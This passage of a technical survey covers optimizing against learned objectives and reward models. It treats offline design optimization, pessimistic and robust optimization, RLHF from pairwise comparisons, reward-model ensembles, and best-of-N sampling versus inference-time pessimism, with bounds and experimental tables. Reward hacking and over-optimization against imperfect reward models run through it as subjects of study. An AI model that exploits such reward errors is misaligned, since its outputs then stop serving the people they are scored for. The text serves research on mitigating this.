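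If new evaluations of $f$ are possible, the fitted $\hat f$ can be checked by computing the path and comparing the predictions along it with the true values. In the example with 1,000 elements, checking every visited set takes 95,050 evaluations. Running the greedy algorithm on $f$ itself takes the same number, so anyone able to do the full check wouldn't need $\hat f$. Checking only the 100 sets that the algorithm adopts takes far fewer evaluations. It would detect overestimates like those for the bad group, but not good elements that the algorithm rejected because $\hat f$ underestimated their value. Correcting $\hat f$ with the new values also changes the path, so the corrected version needs another check.

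### Learning from improvement paths

Qian and colleagues also built a practical method, Uncertainty-aware Gradient-guided Trajectory Learning (UGTL), on the idea of accuracy along a path. Since the real path is unknown, UGTL constructs artificial ones from the data. Each path starts at a low-scoring design and moves through nearby designs whose scores are close to or above the best so far. UGTL favors steps that follow the gradient of the average of ten models, but less strongly where the models disagree. It keeps the half of the paths that improve most and trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce similar ones. It then uses the model to generate paths, with a target final score 30 or 50 percent above the best in the data.

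The tests of UGTL used five tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark for optimization from fixed data sets. Two tasks concern the shape of a walking robot, one the composition of a superconductor, and two the design of short DNA sequences that bind to a protein. Each method proposes 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one. UGTL had the best average rank of 25 methods, at 3.1. The runner-up, at 4.8, trains its model to rank designs rather than to predict their values.

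| Task | Best in the data | Gradient ascent | Learning to rank | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.920 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.509 | 0.535 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.956 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.655 | 0.674 |

On both robot tasks, plain gradient ascent on a learned objective did worse than picking the best design in the data. On the DNA tasks it did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods, and on the one with shorter sequences it beat UGTL. The data for that task include about half of the 65,536 possible sequences, so a model has to predict values for only the other half. UGTL's lead over learning to rank is also small. On three of the five tasks, it is less than UGTL's standard deviation across eight runs.

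UGTL's way of constructing paths seems to help. Qian and colleagues put its paths into three other path-based methods, leaving the rest of each unchanged, and results improved in 13 of 15 cases. But they describe the link between their theorems and UGTL as "motivational rather than a formal implication". Their tests of the paths don't show whether the theorems' condition held, because they measured smoothness and the true values of the designs, not the error of the learned objective. Taking the best of 128 proposals is also easier than the task in the theorems, because only one proposal has to be good, though someone has to evaluate all 128 to find it.

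### Ranking instead of predicting

An optimizer that only compares inputs doesn't need accurate values at all. If $\hat f$ puts every input in the right order, its maximum is the true maximum, however wrong the predictions are. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that the order matters mainly between near-optimal designs and the rest. They define the ranking error as

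$$\Pr\big[\hat f(x)\le\hat f(x')\big],$$

where $x$ is a random near-optimal design and $x'$ a random worse one.

Their bound on this error is the sum of the ranking error on the training pairs, two terms that shrink as the dataset grows, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce the mismatch term. If the data contain no near-optimal designs, this term can be as large as 1, which makes the bound useless. Lyu and colleagues developed a ranking method that reshapes the training distribution to reduce the mismatch, and they report that it outperformed twenty existing methods.

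They also conclude that ranking has better guarantees than predicting values, but their argument for this is weaker. They compare two upper bounds, and the bound for predicted values requires a minimum gap between near-optimal and worse designs. A continuous function usually has designs just above and just below the threshold, which leaves no such gap. This bound also omits the mismatch term, which is justified if half the data are near-optimal designs but not if such designs are rare.

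A small ranking error doesn't guarantee a good choice either. In the first section's example with a million responses, the ranking error by this definition is about one in a million, yet the optimizer returns the worthless response. For the highest-scoring input to be near-optimal, at least one near-optimal input has to score higher than every input that isn't. This is the weakest sufficient condition for an optimizer that always finds the top score. It allows almost any error in the values, but a single large overestimate can violate it.

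Lyu and colleagues relate the remaining error to the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. They find that when this distance is large, no method limited to the existing data can avoid overoptimistic predictions.

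## Robust optimization over the objectives the data allow

A finite sample usually fits many different objectives. Robust optimization keeps all of them in an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ and chooses the option whose worst value over the set is highest:

$$\max_x\ \min_{g\in\mathcal U}\ g(x).$$

If the true objective $f$ is in the set, the chosen option's true value is at least its lowest value under any objective in the set, so the result can't be worse than this worst-case prediction.

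In the example with ten groups, suppose the groups are known, but not which one is good. The uncertainty set then contains ten functions, one for each group that could be good. Robust optimization takes 10 elements from each group, which are worth 19 whichever group is good, rather than a whole group, which could be worth only 1.

In distributionally robust optimization, the uncertainty set contains probability distributions, and the optimizer maximizes the average value under the worst of them. Suppose a short answer is worth 1 to some users and 0 to the rest, a long answer is the reverse, and a medium answer is worth 0.3 to everyone. If the uncertainty set consists of the two groups' reward functions, the medium answer is best, because each of the others is worth 0 to one group. But if the set consists of distributions over users in which each group makes up between 40 and 60 percent, a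 short or long answer beats the medium one, because it is worth at least 0.4 on average.

For reward models, the two kinds of set can be equivalent. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) allow any distribution over reward functions within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward model. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They prove that this set can be replaced by the set of all reward functions within $\delta$ of the learned one, because a policy's average reward depends only on the mean reward of each response.

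### The pessimism inequality

Suppose the error of the learned objective at each input $x$ is at most $w(x)$, so $|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\le w(x)$. The greedy choice $\hat x$ maximizes $\hat f$. Its regret is

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)=\big[f(x^*)-\hat f(x^*)\big]+\big[\hat f(x^*)-\hat f(\hat x)\big]+\big[\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)\big]\le w(x^*)+w(\hat x),$$

because the middle term is never positive. The term $w(\hat x)$ is the dangerous one, since the optimizer may choose an input where the possible error is huge.

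The worst value of $x$ over all functions within these limits is $\hat f(x)-w(x)$. Let $\tilde x$ be the input that maximizes this lower estimate. Then

$$f(\tilde x)\ \ge\ \hat f(\tilde x)-w(\tilde x)\ \ge\ \hat f(x^*)-w(x^*)\ \ge\ f(x^*)-2w(x^*).$$

The regret is now at most $2w(x^*)$, however large $w$ is at other inputs. If $w$ is the same everywhere, pessimism changes nothing, and both bounds reduce to the $2\eta$ of the naive argument.

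*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the difference with an option that appears rarely in the data and looks good by chance. In the similar example below, each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and $w$ is two standard errors.

| Option | Measurements | True value | Estimate | $w$ | Estimate minus $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
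| B | 400 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 2 | −0.50 |

The greedy optimizer picks C and loses 0.8, while the pessimistic one picks B and loses 0.2, within its guarantee of 0.4. With these sample sizes, C would have the highest estimate in about 21 percent of data sets, but the highest lower estimate in only about 0.5 percent.

Pessimism differs from choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, C has a posterior mean of 0.75 and A has 0.69, so a Bayesian would choose C. If the prior is right, the Bayesian rule gives the highest value on average. Pessimism needs no prior, but it can reject a good gamble.

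Robust optimization also can't find a good option that the data don't cover. Suppose a fourth option is worth 5 but nobody has measured it. Its $w$ is as large as the whole range of possible values, so the optimizer ranks it last, and a guarantee of $2w(x^*)$ is useless. Jin and colleagues extend the inequality to sequences of decisions and prove that, for a class of linear problems, no method can improve much on the resulting bound. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) expresses the limit using the ratio of how often a better policy would reach a situation to how often the data include it. If the data never include a situation that the better policy would reach, the ratio is infinite and consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

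But the inequality also holds with any other input $x$ in place of $x^*$. Even if the best option is poorly measured, the pessimistic choice is at most $2w(x)$ worse than any well-measured option $x$.

### Pessimism with pairwise comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies pessimism to learning from human preferences. It assumes the true reward is linear in $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. From $n$ comparisons, the learner computes the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ of $\theta^*$.

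The estimate is accurate only in directions that the comparisons measure. The matrix $\Sigma$ records these directions. It is the average of $zz^\top$ over the comparisons, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. With high probability, the true parameters lie in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that is narrow in well-measured directions and wide in the others. This ellipsoid is the uncertainty set. If $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of a policy $\pi$, the policy's worst value over the set is

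$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;b_n\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\|,$$

where $b_n$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $v$ is a fixed reference vector. (The full formula adds a small regularization term to $\Sigma$.)

Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest worst value has regret of at most a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Lambda=\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|,$$

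with probability at least $1-\delta$. The assumption is that $\Lambda$ stays bounded, meaning that the comparisons measure the best policy's features well. Under this assumption, no method can achieve a better rate than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from constants.

The greedy policy has no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has one prompt and four possible responses. The true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

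| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$, all with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one, with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Only the single comparison between responses 2 and 3 gives information about the first feature. The rater prefers the worse response in that comparison about 27 percent of the time. When this happens and there are many comparisons of responses 1 and 2, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, so the greedy policy picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. More comparisons of those two responses don't help, and the theorem gives an average regret of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

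The pessimistic policy, with $v=0$, heavily penalizes responses 1 and 2 because the first feature is very uncertain. It chooses response 3 or 4, and with enough data it chooses response 4. The data contain no comparisons with response 4, but its only feature is the difference between responses 1 and 2, which the data measure very well. So a pessimistic policy can choose a response that never appears in the data if the structure of the reward function links it to responses that do.

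The penalty needs a reference vector because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so without a reference the penalty can be very large, even though this feature can't affect the choice. Subtracting one response's features from both removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In the example with four responses, however, the most common response is number 2, and responses 3 and 4 are uncertain relative to it, so the pessimistic policy would stay with response 1 or 2 and lose at least 1 every time.

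The rates are also a poor guide to how much data a real system needs. According to Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents a prompt and response with 4,096 features. Getting $\sqrt{d/n}$ down to 0.1 would therefore take about 410,000 comparisons, even if $\Lambda$ and the constants were 1. The proof also has a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward, because raters almost always prefer a much better response, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. For a difference of 5, this factor is about 150 and raises the number of comparisons to about 9 billion.

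The guarantee doesn't cover reward models whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear reward functions includes a term that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

### Reward-model ensembles

There is no formula for a neural network's uncertainty, so developers usually train several reward models and use the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such ensembles as the predominant approach. The models can share one pretrained network and differ only in a small added part, which saves computation.

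*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score is robust optimization over a set that contains only the ensemble's members. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization.

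The main objection to using an ensemble is that its members can share errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), one reward model picked the best of several responses and other reward models scored its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the response also overestimated it. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more, and two of them picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning is therefore likely to be too narrow an uncertainty set.

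*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. But reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

Disagreement among ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates long answers by 1 point, their scores are the same as if long answers were 1 point better and the members were right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this argument to prove that the scores alone can't identify shared errors, so developers need outside evidence of quality.

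If each pair of members has an error correlation of $\rho$, averaging $J$ members reduces the error as much as averaging

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For four reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is uncertain because they measured errors against another learned model. Independent noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four, while any error it has in common with them is invisible.

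Ensembles can still help. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model wrote for each of 120 math problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, choosing the one with the highest minimum score did so for 13, and using only the reward model that had done best on separate data did so for 9. The full ensemble was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than its members were on average. No other rule was reliably better than the plain average, though a test with so few correct answers could easily miss a small difference.

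### Deriving the penalty from KL-robust optimization

Hahami and colleagues show that the three ensemble rules are related. They represent uncertainty about a response's reward as a distribution $p$, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imagined adversary replaces $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in proportion to its KL divergence from $p$:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

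The minimum comes from reweighting $p$ in proportion to $e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low scores. When $\beta$ is very large, any change is too expensive and the result is the average score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

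Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in policy training, so the variance penalty has no separate setting to tune. They chose this for simplicity and note that the two coefficients can differ.

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0. The average is 0.8.

| $\beta$ | Exact robust reward | Average minus variance$/2\beta$ |
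|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −8.09 |

When $\beta$ is small, the variance formula is too pessimistic and gives values below every member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71 percent of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as a default, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score.

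The adversary can only reweight scores that have nonzero probability under $p$. If all the ensemble members overrate a response by the same amount, this method keeps the error. And if $p$ comes from a single reward model that returns one score, the adversary has no other score to shift weight to. The Wasserstein set of Wang and colleagues avoids this limitation because it includes rewards that no reward model has predicted.

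The penalty follows from the decision to guard against the worst case, so the derivation doesn't prove that pessimism is the right response to uncertainty. In the same paper, a Bayesian argument leads to a formula with the opposite sign, under which uncertainty raises the reward.

### Sets that are too small or too wide

The pessimism inequality requires the uncertainty set to contain the true objective. Suppose the true errors can be up to $c$ times as large as $w$, with $c>1$. The same proof then gives

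$$f(x^*)-f(\tilde x)\ \le\ (c+1)\,w(x^*)+(c-1)\,w(\tilde x).$$

The bound again includes the uncertainty of the chosen option, and an optimizer may again pick an input where $w$ is much too small. In the three-option example, the pessimistic optimizer would choose C if $w$ for C were 0.5 instead of 2.

Wider sets are safer but weaken the guarantee. If $w$ is three times as large as necessary, the bound on regret doubles, from two to four times the true error limit at $x^*$. Some widening is unavoidable, though, because covering a million options at once with 95 percent confidence requires a $w$ of about 5.5 standard errors if the errors are normal, compared with 2 for a single option.

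Setting $w$ may also require knowing where the training data came from. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that earlier pessimistic methods assumed either that the data came from the base policy or that developers had a policy known to be close to the one that produced the data. Its method needs neither assumption. Other methods apply pessimism during training, through chi-squared regularization, or at inference time, when selecting responses.

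If the set is wide enough, the learned objective no longer affects the policy. Suppose the set allows any score from 0 to 1 for every response. The worst score is then 0 for every response, so an optimizer with a KL penalty returns the base policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, the result can be much worse. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a very large $\delta$ leads to a uniform policy, which produces gibberish because it gives every string of tokens the same probability.

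Wang and colleagues argue that the usual form of robustness is too cautious because it protects against a low absolute value. They instead minimize the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's value and that of the best policy under the same reward function. Suppose three responses have learned scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the errors in these scores can add up to at most 2. Maximizing the worst-case value gives each response a probability of one third, because spreading the probability evenly limits the damage from one large error. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives them probabilities of about 52, 47 and 2 percent, which still hedges between the top two responses but makes more use of the ranking. They prove that minimizing regret achieves at least as high a true reward as maximizing the worst-case value when the learned ranking is correct.

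In their experiment, a separate reward model scored a small language model throughout training. Training on a single reward model raised this score by at most 1.20 or 1.27, depending on the algorithm. The largest gain from an ensemble was 0.94 with the average score and 1.00 with a penalty for disagreement. Maximizing the worst-case value gained at most 0.79, while the best regret version gained 1.43. These are peak scores, so they don't measure how well each method limits the damage if training continues for too long.

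*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on new responses. In its account, the model quickly finds responses that some members of an ensemble, but not all, score too highly. The paper also derives an optimal level of conservatism, beyond which the damage grows disproportionately. This result assumes that the damage follows a particular power law.

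Finally, the optimizer must find the option with the highest worst-case value. Subtracting $w$ from $\hat f$ can destroy the structure that makes $\hat f$ easy to optimize, so the search can become intractable, as it can with erroneous oracles.

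## Best-of-N selection with a learned reward model

Best-of-N samples $N$ responses from the base policy and selects the one the reward model scores highest. This takes only $N$ evaluations of the reward model, whereas finding the highest-scoring response among all possible ones can be intractable. Liu and colleagues point out that the method works with almost any language model.

The method's only setting is $N$, which controls how hard it optimizes. With $N=1$, the reward model has no influence. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the response that the reward model scores highest. The bounds in this section are on regret relative to a better policy.

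### Policy coverage

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that gives better responses than the base policy. It could be a well-trained model or a hypothetical one that gives only correct answers. Best-of-N can return only responses sampled from the base policy, so its chances of matching $\pi^*$ depend on how often the base policy gives the responses that $\pi^*$ would give.

The density ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is how many times more likely a policy $\pi$ is than the base policy to give response $y$. (The prompt is fixed, so the formulas leave it out.) The policy's coverage coefficient is its average density ratio, and its uniform coverage coefficient is the largest one:

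$$C_\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],\qquad C^\infty_\pi=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

A low coefficient means good policy coverage. The lowest possible value is 1, for the base policy itself.

Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 10 percent of the time, and $\pi^*$ gives only the correct answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer is ten times as likely under $\pi^*$, so the coverage coefficient and the uniform coefficient are both 10. They differ when the density ratio varies across responses. If 90 percent of a policy's responses have a ratio of 2 and the other 10 percent have a ratio of 100, the coverage coefficient is 11.8 and the uniform coefficient is 100.

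The coverage coefficient limits how inaccurate the reward model can be on another policy's responses. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of $\hat r$ on responses from the base policy, and let $\Delta(y)=|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|$. Then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\Delta]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}.$$

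The first step is a change of measure, which reweights the base policy's responses by their density ratios. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because the mean of the squared ratio under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals the mean of the ratio under $\pi$.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the average error is at most 0.1 for a policy with a coefficient of 4, but it can reach 1 for one with a coefficient of 400. The first section's limit of $\sqrt{m/p}$ on the error at a single input is a special case, since a policy that always gives one response of probability $p$ has a coefficient of $1/p$.

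### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Huang and colleagues prove that poor coverage hurts every algorithm that relies on the reward model, however many responses it draws. Take any base policy, any algorithm, and any $C$ between 16 and the largest coefficient possible for that base policy. Then there are a reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$, a true reward, and a policy $\pi^*$ with a coefficient of at most $C$ such that the algorithm's regret against $\pi^*$ is at least

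$$\frac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $C=400$, this is 0.25.

A simple example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the responses fall into 400 groups that are equally likely under the base policy. Responses in one group are worth 1 and all others are worth 0, but the reward model scores every response 0. Its error is 1 on one response in 400, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 and $\varepsilon=0.05$. A policy that gives only responses from the valuable group has a coefficient of 400 and a value of 1. Because every group has the same score, the algorithm can't identify the valuable one. It picks from at least one group with probability at most 1/400, and if that group is the valuable one, the regret is more than 0.99.

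This is far worse than 0.25, but the theorem also covers base policies whose responses don't divide so neatly. Its proof again uses a reward model that scores everything 0, and the choice of true reward depends on what the algorithm does. If the algorithm strays far from the base policy, it does worse than the base policy under some true reward. If it stays close, then under some true reward it does worse than a policy that strays further.

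### The two terms of the best-of-N bound

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-N is, apart from constants,

$$\text{regret}\ \lesssim\ \frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N ,$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$. It holds once $N$ is at least a constant times $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few responses. Its derivation uses a hypothetical selector that knows $\pi^*$. The selector goes through the $N$ responses and accepts each with probability equal to its density ratio divided by a cap $M$. If no ratio exceeds $M$, the accepted response has distribution $\pi^*$. Otherwise, the selector returns responses with ratios above $M$ too rarely, but these make up at most $C/M$ of the responses from $\pi^*$. The chance that it accepts nothing is roughly $e^{-N/M}$. With $M=N/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$,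 that chance is about $\varepsilon$, and the underrepresented share is at most $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)/N$.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring sample in the batch, so even without access to $\pi^*$, its score is at least as high as the imaginary selector's. This is step 3 of the naive argument from the first section, applied to a batch instead of all inputs.

The second term comes from errors in that score. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is in the batch, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the response's probability under the base policy. The density ratio of best-of-N to the base policy is therefore at most $N$, and so is the coverage coefficient. By the change-of-measure inequality, the score's average error on the responses best-of-N selects is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt N$.

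The table shows the bound for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=10$, without the constants.

| $N$ | Too few responses | Reward model error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 439 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two terms are equal at $N\approx277$, where the bound is 0.33, only slightly above its exact minimum. An optimal method would have a bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, or about 0.03.

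A more accurate reward model doesn't close this gap. With $N$ tuned, the bound for best-of-N shrinks like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the optimal one shrinks like $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the best-of-N bound falls only to about 0.08 and the optimal one to 0.003. Huang and colleagues prove that for every $N$, there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which best-of-N has a regret of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the slower rate is not an artifact of their analysis.

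### Why tuning N is not enough

Best-of-N falls short because it puts nearly all its probability on roughly the top $1/N$ of the base policy's responses. If every response is rare and no two scores are equal, its coverage coefficient is exactly $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$.

By comparison, the policy with density ratios of 2 and 100 has an average ratio of just 11.8, because only 10 percent of its responses are very rare under the base policy. To reproduce this policy, the imaginary selector needs a cap of 100 and about 300 responses for a 95 percent chance of accepting one. With that many responses, best-of-N has a coefficient of about 150, so its possible error is about 3.6 times that of the policy it is meant to match.

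The KL divergence barely reflects this difference. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite an upper bound of $\ln N-1+1/N$ on the divergence of best-of-N from the base policy when the scores are the true rewards. For $N=300$ the bound is only 4.7. Doubling $N$ doubles the coverage coefficient but adds less than 0.7 to the bound.

Best-of-N does better if the uniform coefficient $C^\infty$ is also small, because the first term of the bound becomes $e^{-N/C^\infty}$, which falls much faster as $N$ grows. With $C^\infty=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 46 responses give a bound of about 0.08. Tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if $C=C^\infty$. This equality holds when every answer is either right or wrong and $\pi^*$ gives the correct answers in their original proportions.

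### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism that achieves the optimal rate. It applies the pessimism of the previous section to whole policies. By the change-of-measure inequality, the true value of any policy $\pi$ is at least

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

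for any $\beta>0$. The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest lower estimate is the one that maximizes $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac\beta2C_\pi$. This amounts to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, which is $(C_\pi-1)/2$ in the paper's definition.

The regret bound follows as it did for single inputs. The chosen policy's lower estimate is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, so its regret is at most

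$$\varepsilon\sqrt C+\frac\beta2C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, this equals $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$. It matches the lower bound for all algorithms up to a constant.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot\frac{\max\{0,\ \hat r(y)-\lambda\}}{\beta}.$$

It never gives a response that scores below the cutoff $\lambda$. Above the cutoff, the density ratio rises in proportion to the score. To sample from this policy approximately, the method works as follows:

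1. Draw $N$ responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{0,\hat r(y)-\lambda\}/\beta$ over these responses is 1.
3. Go through a second batch of $N$ responses and accept each with probability $\max\{0,\hat r(y)-\lambda\}/(R-\lambda)$, where $R$ is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first response accepted, or another random response if none is.

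Suppose that 90 of 100 responses score 0.2, nine score 0.8 and one scores 1. With $\beta=0.05$, the cutoff is 0.32. If the second batch has the same mix of scores, inference-time pessimism returns the top-scoring response about 14 percent of the time and one of the nine others about 86 percent of the time. Best-of-100 would always return the top-scoring one. If that response is worthless and the other scores are right, best-of-100 gets 0, while pessimism averages about 0.69. If all the scores are right, pessimism averages about 0.17 less than best-of-100. A smaller $\beta$ makes the method greedier, and at 0.005 it returns the top-scoring response 46 percent of the time.

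The target policy doesn't depend on $N$, so drawing more responses only improves the approximation. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every large enough $N$, so accuracy can fall as $N$ grows, but not below the guaranteed level. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=10$, this requires about 3,300 responses, again ignoring constants. Best-of-N needs fewer at its best setting, but Huang and colleagues prove that any method with the optimal rate needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ responses.

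Someone still has to choose $\beta$, and the ideal value depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which are usually unknown. But even if both are known, best-of-N can't achieve the optimal rate in general, because $N$ controls both how many responses are sampled and how heavily the selection relies on the scores.

### Experiments on math and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, and on harder questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single response from the base policy, so a rise from 40 to 60 percent correct is a change of 50 percent. Both methods could use up to 8,192 responses per question. The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

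| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses was worse than taking one at random, and pessimism prevented this loss. With the strongest, pessimism improved results less than best-of-N did. The comparison favors pessimism because $\beta$ was tuned for each case while $N$ was fixed at a very large value. When Huang and colleagues tuned $N$ as well, the two methods performed about equally. They suspect this is because the answers are either right or wrong, a case in which tuned best-of-N should in theory be nearly optimal.

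The strong reward model, Armo-RM, also shows that mean squared error can overstate the harm from a reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues plotted its scores for all the responses to one GSM8K question. The highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so best-of-N with a large enough $N$ would always choose correctly despite the model's errors.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) develops this idea into a theory in which best-of-N can keep improving with $N$ if correct responses dominate among the highest scores, and gets worse if incorrect ones do. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), in contrast, calls a rise and later fall in true reward "an inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. This can't hold for every reward model, since a perfect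 one would always rank the best response highest. In some of the tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy also kept rising with $N$ throughout the range they tried.

### Penalties for unusual responses and softer selection

Inference-time pessimism penalizes distance from the base policy whether or not the reward model is wrong about a response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative in practice, because it also penalizes unusual responses that are better. They instead train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a penalty from each new response's score in proportion to the network's squared error on that response. The error should be large when a response is unlike the training data.

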